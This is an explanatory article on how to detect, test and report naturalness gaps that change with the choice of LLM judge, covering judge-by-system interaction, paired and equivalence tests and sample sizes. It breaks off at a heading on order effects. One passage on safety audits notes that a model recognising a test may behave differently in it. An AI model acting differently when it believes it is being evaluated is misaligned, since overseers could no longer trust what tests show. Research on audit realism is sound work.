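# When a naturalness gap depends on the LLM judge: how to test, interpret and report it

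## What an LLM judge measures when it rates naturalness

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts from other systems or from people. One quality it can rate is naturalness, which is how much a conversation, or one side of it, reads or sounds like what real people would say in that situation. Researchers usually use these ratings to compare two systems. The judge rates conversations from both, and the naturalness gap is the difference between their average ratings. Sometimes the gap shrinks, disappears or changes sign when a second judge model rates the same conversations. The gap is then judge-dependent, and researchers have to decide whether it is real.

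### The MirrorBench judge swap

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well language models imitate the people who use chatbots. One of its datasets held 195 conversations between people and chatbots from ChatbotArena, a public collection. For each conversation, an auxiliary model wrote a short description of what the user wanted and how they came across. The imitator then played the user from that description, while an assistant model replied. The assistant could see the real conversation and kept its replies close to the original ones, so the imitator and the real user faced nearly the same context.

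The judge saw the imitation and the real conversation together, in random order, with only the labels A and B. Its prompt asked in which of the two the user sounded more like a real human, and told it to disregard the assistant's messages and the length of the user's. It could answer A, B or tie, and by default it judged each pair three times. The win rate counts a tie as half a win for the imitation:

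win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of judgments

centred win rate = win rate − 0.5

One win, one tie and one loss give (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, or a centred rate of 0, which means the judge picks the imitation as often as the real person. The centred rate is positive when the judge picks the imitation more often than the real person, and negative when it does so less often.

Hathidara and colleagues then fixed GPT-4o as both imitator and assistant and changed only the judge. The centred win rate was clearly positive with GPT-4o or GPT-5 as judge, meaning that these judges rated the imitation as more human than text written by humans. It was near zero or negative with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In another experiment in the paper, with the same imitator, dataset and Claude judge, the raw win rate was 0.499, almost exactly even. A researcher would therefore have reported a gap in favour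 of the machine using only GPT-5, but a draw using only Claude.

The benchmark's other judge scores also varied with the choice of judge. Ratings of how closely the imitation matched the real user's style, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. On a yes-or-no question about whether the user seemed real, asked without a human conversation for comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the other judges gave 0.79 to 0.82.

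The swap covered only one imitator, so it shows that the gap between GPT-4o and real users depends on the judge, but it cannot show that the ranking of imitators does. Hathidara and colleagues write that relying on a single judge can also shift the ordering of models. That may well be true, but their comparison of six imitators used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge (with calibration controls and a check against human annotators). They also suggest that the GPT judges may favour text from their own model family. With one imitator, that is hard to distinguish from a general preference for fluent machine text over human text.

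An experiment from AI safety testing bears more directly on whether rankings depend on the judge. Safety researchers run simulated audits of a model and want the transcripts to look like real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured this with a "realism win rate", which rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing system had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges on the same kind of measure. The absolute win rates and the order of the individual methods for raising realism changed with the judge. The combination of the two main methods came out best under both judges, so a different judge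 can change the size of a gap without changing which condition wins.

### What the ratings are for, and why they have no answer key

Simulated users like those in MirrorBench let developers test a chatbot without recruiting people. As Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, point out, a simulator that does not behave like real users may lead to conclusions that fail to carry over to them. Other researchers rate the naturalness of synthetic dialogue, of chatbot replies and of computer speech. They do not all ask for the same thing:

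- *ToolWeave* (2026), which generates dialogues about using software tools, has a judge score each one from 1 to 5 for "fluency and human-likeness".
- *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 3 for synthetic workplace dialogue, and the top score means that the text could pass as a real meeting transcript.
- *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) includes a speech prompt with only two scores. Any perceivable flaw earns a 0, and a 1 means speech "indistinguishable from human speech".

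A polished, fluent dialogue in which nobody hesitates or interrupts could do well on a fluency scale and badly as a meeting transcript.

Researchers can check a judge's answer to an arithmetic problem, but they can't check a naturalness rating as directly. They often know who wrote the text, but real people write stiff messages too, so authorship is not a measure of naturalness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that one item can have several correct ratings when the criterion is ambiguous or when raters disagree for good reasons. Forcing each rater to pick one rating hides this.

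Human listeners choose differently depending on the question they are asked. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, played the same pairs of clips to two groups. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other chose the agent they would rather talk to. The chance that listeners would pick the speech system Rime over an average system was 68% when they judged human-likeness and 49% when they chose whom to talk to. For Google's system, the corresponding figures were 33% and 49%. If a judge prompt just says "natural", the model's ratings may reflect either of these criteria or a mixture of both.

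A judge that sees only one conversation also can't notice when a phrase is overused across many. A phrase that seems fine once becomes suspicious when it appears in hundreds of outputs. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) extends a common test of naturalness, whether a native speaker could have produced the text, to a whole set of texts and a group of speakers.

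Gul and colleagues trained simulated users with different rewards for naturalness, then ran Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, on their output. With no naturalness reward, Pangram classed on average 34% of the text as human. The figure fell to 13% when the reward was an LLM judge's 1–5 rating, and to 23% when it was the judge's pairwise choice. It rose to 59% when the reward came from a small classifier that the team kept retraining to tell real users from simulated ones. Training a system to satisfy a judge pushes it towards whatever the judge misses, so the result probably overstates how badly judges do on ordinary text. But it does show that what a judge rates as natural can differ from what real users write.

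### Ratings, choices and agreement

In a pointwise rating, the judge scores one conversation on its own, as when ToolWeave's judge gives a dialogue 4 out of 5. The naturalness gap is then the difference between average scores. In a pairwise comparison, as in MirrorBench, the judge chooses the better of two conversations, and the gap is how far the win rate is from one half.

Researchers use two kinds of statistic to measure how well two judges agree, or how well a judge agrees with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual items, corrected for chance. If two judges each call half of 100 conversations natural and give the same verdict on 80, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, often orderings of whole systems. If one judge orders four systems A, B, C, D and another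 orders them B, A, C, D, Spearman's rho is 0.8. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

These statistics can give different impressions of the same judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work through dialogue, compared its judge with human ratings of 360 dialogues. For naturalness, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70. Among pairs of systems that the human ratings clearly separated, the judge matched the human order every time. For coherence, kappa was only 0.51, but the judge still matched the human order for 84.3% of such pairs. Errors on single dialogues partly average out in comparisons between systems.

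### A simple model of a score

To see what a change of judge can do to a gap, it helps to split a score into parts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to do this for LLM ratings with generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that treats a score as an overall mean plus separate effects. For a comparison of systems, a simple version is:

score = overall mean + system + judge severity + judge-by-system interaction + item + noise

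The system term is how good the system is on average across judges. Severity is a judge's tendency to give low or high scores to everything. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular judge scores a particular system than the judge's severity would predict. The item term covers the scenario or topic, since some are easier to make natural than others. Noise covers everything else, including variation between runs of the same judge.

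Now let judge J score systems A and B on the same scenarios, and subtract:

average for A = overall mean + A + severity of J + interaction of J with A + items + noise

average for B = overall mean + B + severity of J + interaction of J with B + items + noise

gap under J = (A − B) + (interaction of J with A − interaction of J with B) + noise

In the gap between a judge's ratings of A and B, the overall mean, the judge's severity and the item effects cancel, but the interaction remains. The A − B part of the gap is the same for every judge, so if the gap differs between judges by more than noise, the difference is due to interaction under this model.

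LLM judges can differ greatly in severity without distorting the naturalness gap each one measures. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges graded Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1000. Their severity differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56. That difference matters a great deal to a student who needs a pass mark, but much less when one judge scores both sets of essays being compared. For the same reason, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which measures how often chatbots break rules of good conduct, compares gaps across judges instead of raw violation rates.

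Interaction can be large too. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models act as counsellors in simulated therapy sessions and also had all five judge the sessions. The scores run from 1 to 5 and measure the quality of counselling, not naturalness, but the arithmetic is the same. The columns are the judges:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
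|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| Score for GPT-5.2 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gap (Claude minus GPT) | −0.18 | +0.16 | +0.29 | +0.77 | +1.45 |
| Average for all five counsellors | 3.75 | 4.27 | 3.38 | 3.45 | 3.23 |

If the judges differed only in severity, the gaps would be about the same. They range from −0.18 to +1.45, while the 95% margins on the individual scores are 0.04 to 0.16. The Claude judge is the strictest of the five on average, yet it gives itself the highest score in the first row.

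The model shows how much of that judge's gap is interaction. The mean of all 25 averages is 3.62. Claude's average is 0.81 above this as a counsellor and 0.39 below it as a judge, so without interaction the score Claude gives itself would be about 4.04. The actual score is 4.84, which is 0.80 more. The same sum predicts 3.54 for GPT-5.2, and Claude gave it 3.39, which is 0.15 less. Of the gap of 1.45, 0.50 is the average difference between the systems and 0.95 is interaction plus any noise left in the averages. Self-preference is an obvious possible explanation, but it cannot be the only one, because Gemini's gap is also well above average and Gemini is neither of the systems being compared.

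The interaction with the judge can be larger than the effect researchers set out to measure. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared ways of prompting the judge. The choice of strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and the interaction between judge and strategy explained 5.6%.

Running the same judge again does not reveal any of this, because it tends to treat a system the same way each time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge, though that figure includes both severity and interaction. Having one judge score more responses does not solve the problem either. On MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, Zhu and colleagues found that a judge picked at random disagreed with the five-judge panel about the best model roughly half the time, whether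 it scored five or fifty responses per question.

Subtracting one system's score from the other's to cancel the judge's severity assumes that the scale has no upper or lower limit. On a 1–5 scale, a lenient judge may give both systems a 5, which hides the difference between them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) handles this by subtracting severity from the log-odds of moving up one score category, which have no upper limit.

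When one judge finds a gap and another does not, the cause may be noise or an error such as a swapped label. The judges may also use the scale differently, with one scoring both systems near the top. They may apply different criteria for "naturalness", with one rewarding fluency and another the messiness of real conversation. Or a judge may favour texts from its own model family. Several of these causes can be present at once, and collecting more conversations reduces only the noise.

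## Planning the comparison before any scores are seen

Researchers can choose the judge, the definition of naturalness, the rating scale and the statistical test before any judge scores the conversations. Each has several defensible options, and it is hard to choose fairly among them after seeing, for example, that GPT-5's scores show a gap and Claude's do not. Researchers can still run a small pilot, as long as they leave its conversations out of the final analysis.

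Take a team that wants to compare two simulated hotel guests, A and B, which it uses to test a booking chatbot.

### Defining naturalness

The team first has to decide whose speech the judge rates, in what setting and in what medium. Here the judge should rate the guest's messages and ignore the chatbot's. A guest typing on a phone may write fragments that would look odd in an email. If the hotel takes bookings by phone call, a judge that reads only the transcript can't rate the voice.

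A few words in the instruction can change the ratings. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) took 120 English recordings by 20 Japanese learners and 4 Americans. They kept a cleaned-up version of each and made three more by running it through programs that take speech apart and rebuild it. 320 listeners, half native English speakers and half native Japanese speakers, gave 15,360 ratings from 1 to 5. Each listener was given one of four instructions: to rate how natural the speech sounded, how human-like, how natural as native speech, or how natural as non-native speech.

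The table shows two gaps calculated from the average ratings. The accent gap is the American speakers' score minus the Japanese speakers' score, using only the cleaned-up recordings. The processing gap is the score of the cleaned-up Japanese-accented recordings minus the score of the same recordings rebuilt by WORLD, generally the lowest-rated program.

| Instruction | Accent gap, English listeners | Accent gap, Japanese listeners | Processing gap, English listeners | Processing gap, Japanese listeners |
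|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.53 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Human-like | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Natural as native speech | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Natural as non-native speech | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Although all the speakers were real people, the accent gap among Japanese listeners was four times as large when the instruction mentioned native speech as when it asked about human-likeness, while the processing gap almost vanished. Different people followed each instruction, so some of the variation may come from the listeners. However, the human-likeness wording gave the largest processing gap in both language groups. The order of the four versions stayed largely the same throughout.

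The definition also affects how well an automatic judge appears to perform. UTMOS is a widely used program that predicts naturalness ratings. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with Japanese listeners' ratings of human-likeness but only 0.24 with their ratings of naturalness as non-native speech. The hotel team should therefore choose one question, such as "How likely is it that a real guest typed these messages in a booking chat?", and ask any human raters it recruits later the same question.

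### Format, ties and scale

Pairwise comparison suits a study of exactly two systems on the same scenarios because it makes the judge look for a difference, which pointwise scores often miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and 67% of the answer pairs tied. In a smaller test with two answers per prompt, picking the higher-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would give over random picking, while asking the judge to compare the two directly achieved 61%. The judge rated general answer quality, but coarse naturalness scores can tie in the same way.

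With pairwise comparison, a team can't tell from a 60% win rate whether either guest sounds natural, and adding a third simulator later means running new comparisons. Pointwise ratings avoid both problems, so a team that expects to add systems may reasonably prefer them.

If the team chooses pairwise comparison, it should show each pair in both orders and decide whether to allow ties and how to count them. Forbidding ties forces the judge to pick a winner even when it finds no difference. Allowing them makes the result depend on how readily the judge calls a tie, which the rest of the prompt can change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts under eight sets of instructions. When the judge gave only a verdict instead of reasoning first, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and one model's score fell from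 53.5 to 49.4 on a scale where 50 is even. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as writing a reference answer, so the change can't be attributed to the missing reasoning alone.

For pointwise ratings, no single scale works best everywhere. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six LLMs to score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when the scores themselves match, not just their order. Overall, it was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On MT-Bench, the benchmark most like a conversation, 0–10 did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. With only 25 items per benchmark, these differences between scales may well be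 noise, but the lower agreement on MT-Bench is less likely to be.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fine scales. They had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and converted all scores to a 1–7 range. The average error against human ratings was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the coarser ones. But their coarse scales used whole numbers, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so both results can hold if finer steps help a little and larger numbers do not. Scales centred on zero are riskier. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

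The hotel team could sensibly use a 1–5 scale with half points and a written description of each whole number. The descriptions need to match the definition of naturalness, or the judge will be scoring two different things.

### Choosing the judges by a written rule

A written rule might read: "On 1 March, take the most capable generally available model from each of three providers, excluding any provider whose model runs guest A or B." Excluding those providers removes the most obvious source of family preference. If the systems under test come from all the major providers, researchers can instead name the affected judges in the plan and state that those judges' scores will not decide the result alone.

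Results from Vaugrante and Hagendorff favor using a small panel of judges over picking the single judge that agrees best with people on some benchmark. Across 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity, so no model was consistently best. Averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%.

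High accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate gap either. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study in which an annotator reads patients' records and marks whether a drug caused side effects. The true effect was 1.0. An annotator that was right 85% of the time and made random errors estimated it at 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time but gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because their error rates depended on whether the patient had taken the drug. In a naturalness gap, errors that depend on the system being judged are part of the judge-by-system interaction.

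They found a similar pattern in real data when they had eight models regrade essays from a trial of a literacy programme. Human grading gave an effect of 0.44. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect. The largest effect from any model was 0.35, and that model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores.

The plan should also fix each judge's exact version, settings and full prompt. A provider can change the model behind a general name. Yorke compared runs from May and August under one such name and could not distinguish a change of model from ordinary variation. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of LLMs as annotators in social science, recommends treating the model and the prompt as parts of the measuring instrument and comparing at least two combinations of them.

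### The smallest gap that matters and the sample size

With enough conversations, even a gap of 0.02 points can be statistically significant. The team therefore needs to decide how large a gap would change what it does, such as which simulator it uses. Say it chooses 0.2 points on the 1–5 scale.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two systems on the same items:

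number of scenarios = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here d is the smallest gap that matters, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between A's and B's scores on the same scenario. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d.

Suppose that in a pilot the scores of each system have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that A's and B's scores have a correlation of 0.4 across scenarios. Then:

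s² = 0.8² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.768

number of scenarios = 2.80² × 0.768 / 0.2² ≈ 151

Without shared scenarios, the team would need about 250 conversations per system. To detect a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would need about 600 shared scenarios. Using software for this calculation needs care. Kotawala gives the example of two systems that succeed on 65% and 60% of items. The correct number of shared items is 1,028, but users who multiply the output of common tools such as G*Power by one minus the correlation get 515.

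The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. Conversations with the same guest profile tend to resemble each other, so ten conversations for each of 15 profiles can't be counted as 150 independent scenarios. Miller (2024) shows how to correct for such clusters in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

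Adding scenarios usually helps more than scoring the same ones repeatedly. In one of Miller's examples, random variation between answers makes up two thirds of the variance. Sampling two answers per question reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. The same arithmetic applies to repeated ratings from a judge.

The 151 scenarios are enough to detect one judge's gap, but may not be enough to show that two judges' gaps differ. To check, the team needs the standard deviation, across scenarios, of the difference between the two judges' gaps. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.2 across scenarios, the variance of that difference is 2 × 0.768 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.229, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 241 scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes 151.

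These correlations must be between gaps, not raw scores, because two judges can give high scores to easy scenarios and still disagree about which guest is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same point about planning a study that combines a judge's ratings with human ones. In Landesberg's data, the judge's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

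### The primary analysis and the meaning of a split

The primary analysis is the one result that decides the team's main claim. For the hotel team, it could be the average gap across the three judges, with a 95% confidence interval, reported next to each judge's own gap. Requiring a significant gap from every judge is stricter but can miss a real gap. If the test for each judge has an 80% chance of detecting the gap and the noise is independent across judges, all three tests detect it only 51% of the time (0.8³).

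For the same reason, two judges can split without disagreeing about anything. With an 80% chance each, exactly one of them finds a significant gap 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even if the true gap is the same for both. The figure is lower when the judges share noise, as they do when they read the same conversations. The plan should therefore define a split by the difference between the gaps and not by which judge falls below p = 0.05. It could set out the possible results like this:

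- If the average gap favours A and the judges' gaps differ by no more than noise, the team reports the average.
- If every judge favours A but the sizes clearly differ, it reports that A is ahead and gives the range.
- If one judge finds a gap and another's confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, and the difference between them exceeds noise, the gap is judge-dependent. The team makes no claim about which guest is more natural until it has human ratings. It does the same if two judges find clear gaps in opposite directions.
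- If one judge finds a gap and another's interval includes both 0 and 0.2, the result is undecided, and the team scores a second batch of scenarios whose size the plan already gives.

Yorke also recommends choosing a few plausible alternative instructions in advance and running each twice, so that readers can compare the effect of changing the instructions with the effect of rerunning the judge with the same instructions.

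### What it costs to choose a judge afterwards

Suppose there is no real gap, and a team tries five judges and reports whichever one finds a gap. If the five tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. If the team would report only a gap in favour of its own system, the chance is 2.5% for each test and 12% across all five.

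Judges that read the same conversations make some of the same errors, which lowers these figures. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) shows how much overlap can matter, although it compares statistical analyses of the same data, not judges. LLM analysts proposed analyses over ten rounds for experiments with no real effect. Reporting the most significant one gave false positives in 8.8% to 12.1% of experiments, while ten independent tests would give 40%. When the analysts had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

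But this arithmetic assumes that each judge is wrong only by chance. A judge that systematically scores one system higher can have a false positive rate far above 5%, and the team is more likely to find such a judge if it tries more of them.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes a scientific conclusion. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels showed a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and some combination reversed it in 68.3%.

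Those figures come from searching about 90 or more combinations per task, so chance alone could produce many of the false positives. More worryingly, a single model, GPT-4o, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, compared with 8% for random labels. Some of these differences may be real, with human labels that were too few or too noisy to reveal them. Even so, if five judges each had a 26% false positive rate and their errors were independent, at least one would find a false gap 78% of the time.

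The choice of model can also reverse a published finding. A study that used human labels found that Russian state television news links officials more often to good economic news than to bad. When Yang and Wang had eight models relabel the news, two gave the opposite result.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every combination tried. A team that decides to switch judges after seeing the scores can still commit to the new judge and then test it on new conversations. That test only guards against a lucky sample, so readers also need the results from the judges that the team dropped.

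## Checking that the judges really disagree

Suppose the hotel team has scored 77 scenarios with two judges. Guest A leads by 0.30 points with judge 1 and by 0.10 with judge 2. Based on the standard deviation from the pilot, each gap has a standard error of about 0.10, so judge 1's gap is three standard errors from zero (p = 0.003) and judge 2's is one (p = 0.32). These p-values don't establish a split that needs explaining, because the plan defines a split by the difference between the gaps, which neither p-value measures.

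### Testing the difference between two gaps

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, explain that a large change in significance can come from a small, non-significant change in the quantity being estimated. For example, two runs of the same experiment can quite plausibly give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 (Gelman, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, 2019). Those results are about 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the difference of 1.5 between them has a standard error of 1.4.

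The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles. In 111 of them, researchers had tested an effect separately in females and males and taken the differing p-values as evidence of a sex difference.

The hotel team needs to compare the difference between the judges' gaps, 0.20, with its own standard error:

standard error of the difference = √(0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × r × 0.10 × 0.10)

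Here r is the correlation between the two estimated gaps. If the estimates are independent, r is 0 and the standard error of their difference is 0.14. Then z = 0.20 / 0.14 = 1.4 (p = 0.16), which is weak evidence that the judges disagree.

But the judges read the same conversations. If guest A happened to write a few unusually convincing messages, both judges' gaps went up, and the shared increase cancels when the team subtracts one gap from the other. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.10 and z rises to 2.0 (p = 0.046). Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap would miss this, because they overlap (0.10 to 0.50 and −0.10 to 0.30) whatever r is.

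In practice the team does not need to estimate r. It can run a paired test:

1. For each scenario and each judge, subtract B's score from A's.
2. For each scenario, subtract judge 2's result from judge 1's. If judge 1 gives the guests 4.5 and 3.5 and judge 2 gives both a 4, the gaps are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1.
3. Divide the average of these differences by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.

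This is a test of the judge-by-system interaction, since severity and shared luck both cancel.

For pairwise choices without ties, the corresponding test is McNemar's, which uses only the scenarios where the judges choose differently. Suppose the judges compare guests A and B in 200 scenarios. In 30 of them judge 1 picks A and judge 2 picks B, and in 14 it is the other way round. A's win rate is then (30 − 14) / 200 = 8 percentage points higher under judge 1, and z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.4.

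A bootstrap works for either format and is easier to adapt to more complicated designs. The team draws 77 scenarios at random from its 77, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates both gaps and their difference, and repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate confidence interval. All the scores for a scenario have to stay together in each draw, or the correlation between the judges is lost. If several scenarios share a guest profile, the team should draw whole profiles instead of individual scenarios.

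*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used a bootstrap of this kind to compare neighbouring models on leaderboards. Each resample drew the same prompts for both models and one of ten judge runs for each prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard, a test made of real users' prompts, were too close to separate. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, and the same six pairs would have stayed unresolved even if the judge had always given the same verdict.

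Three judges give three pairwise differences to test, which makes a false positive more likely than with a single test. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and stops at the first result above 0.05. P-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.40 become 0.036, 0.06 and 0.40, so only one pair of judges clearly disagrees.

### Showing that a gap is absent

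Judge 2's gap was not significant, but that does not show that judge 2 rates the guests equally. Its 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.30, includes both no gap and a gap as large as judge 1's.

To claim that a gap is absent, the team needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every gap large enough to matter. The hotel team set that limit at 0.2 points. The test has two parts, one for each direction:

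distance above −0.2: (0.10 + 0.20) / 0.10 = 3.0 standard errors

distance below 0.2: (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.0 standard error

By the usual convention, both distances must exceed 1.645, which means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The hotel team's plan uses the stricter 95% interval, which requires both distances to exceed 1.96. Judge 2's result fails both requirements. Under the plan, the comparison is undecided even if the paired test gives z = 2.0, so the team scores its second batch of scenarios.

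Suppose that after 308 scenarios judge 2's gap is still 0.10. The standard error is now 0.05 and the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198. The gap passes the equivalence test and is also significantly different from zero. Both results can hold because judge 2 rates A slightly higher, but by less than the team cares about.

Showing that a gap is absent can take more data than finding one. With the pilot's figures and a true gap of zero, a study with 151 scenarios has only about a 60% chance of passing the stricter test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 scenarios if the true gap is zero, or about 600 if it is 0.1.

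The same test can support a claim that two judges agree, provided the whole interval for the difference between their gaps lies within the limits. In the example with r = 0.5, that interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.40, so the true difference could be negligible or twice the smallest gap that matters.

### Noise from repeated calls

A judge can give different answers to exactly the same prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. A common threshold for alpha is 0.8. On 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of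 the time.

The judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed well with themselves on coherence but very poorly on fluency, the quality closest to naturalness. The low agreement on fluency may come partly from the statistic, because alpha tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same score.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers for each of 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. The median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the tasks and reached 56% on one. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also call a tie.

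A single call matched the majority verdict of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three calls, and 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the tasks, 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. It is questionable whether those tasks have a clear verdict at all. If a judge picks A in 28 of 50 calls, it makes more sense to record 0.56 than a win for A, so the hotel team should average repeated verdicts instead of taking the majority.

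Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, reduces the noise but does not reliably remove it. In Yagubyan's study, the rate of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari reran four judges ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, the rate at which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

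More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily better. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-Next to judge MT-Bench comparisons without reasoning. As they raised the temperature from 0.01 to 3.0, the model's consistency across ten runs fell from 0.98 to 0.84, while its agreement with human verdicts fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on a test of factual consistency by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run, and that turning off random sampling lowered accuracy slightly.

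Noise in a judge's scores affects an average gap less than it affects a single score. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. If a judge with that much noise scored both guests once in each of 150 scenarios, the noise would add only about 0.07 to the standard error of the gap. The paired test already includes this noise, because it is part of the variation between scenarios. In Ayyagari's data, no model's overall win or loss against the reference model changed between runs under any of the judges. But on another benchmark, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, in four of its ten runs.

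The hotel team can still use a second run to check its method. If it applies the paired test to two runs of judge 1, as if they came from different judges, the difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, something changed between the runs, and the team should find out what before comparing judge 1 with judge 2.

### Order effects

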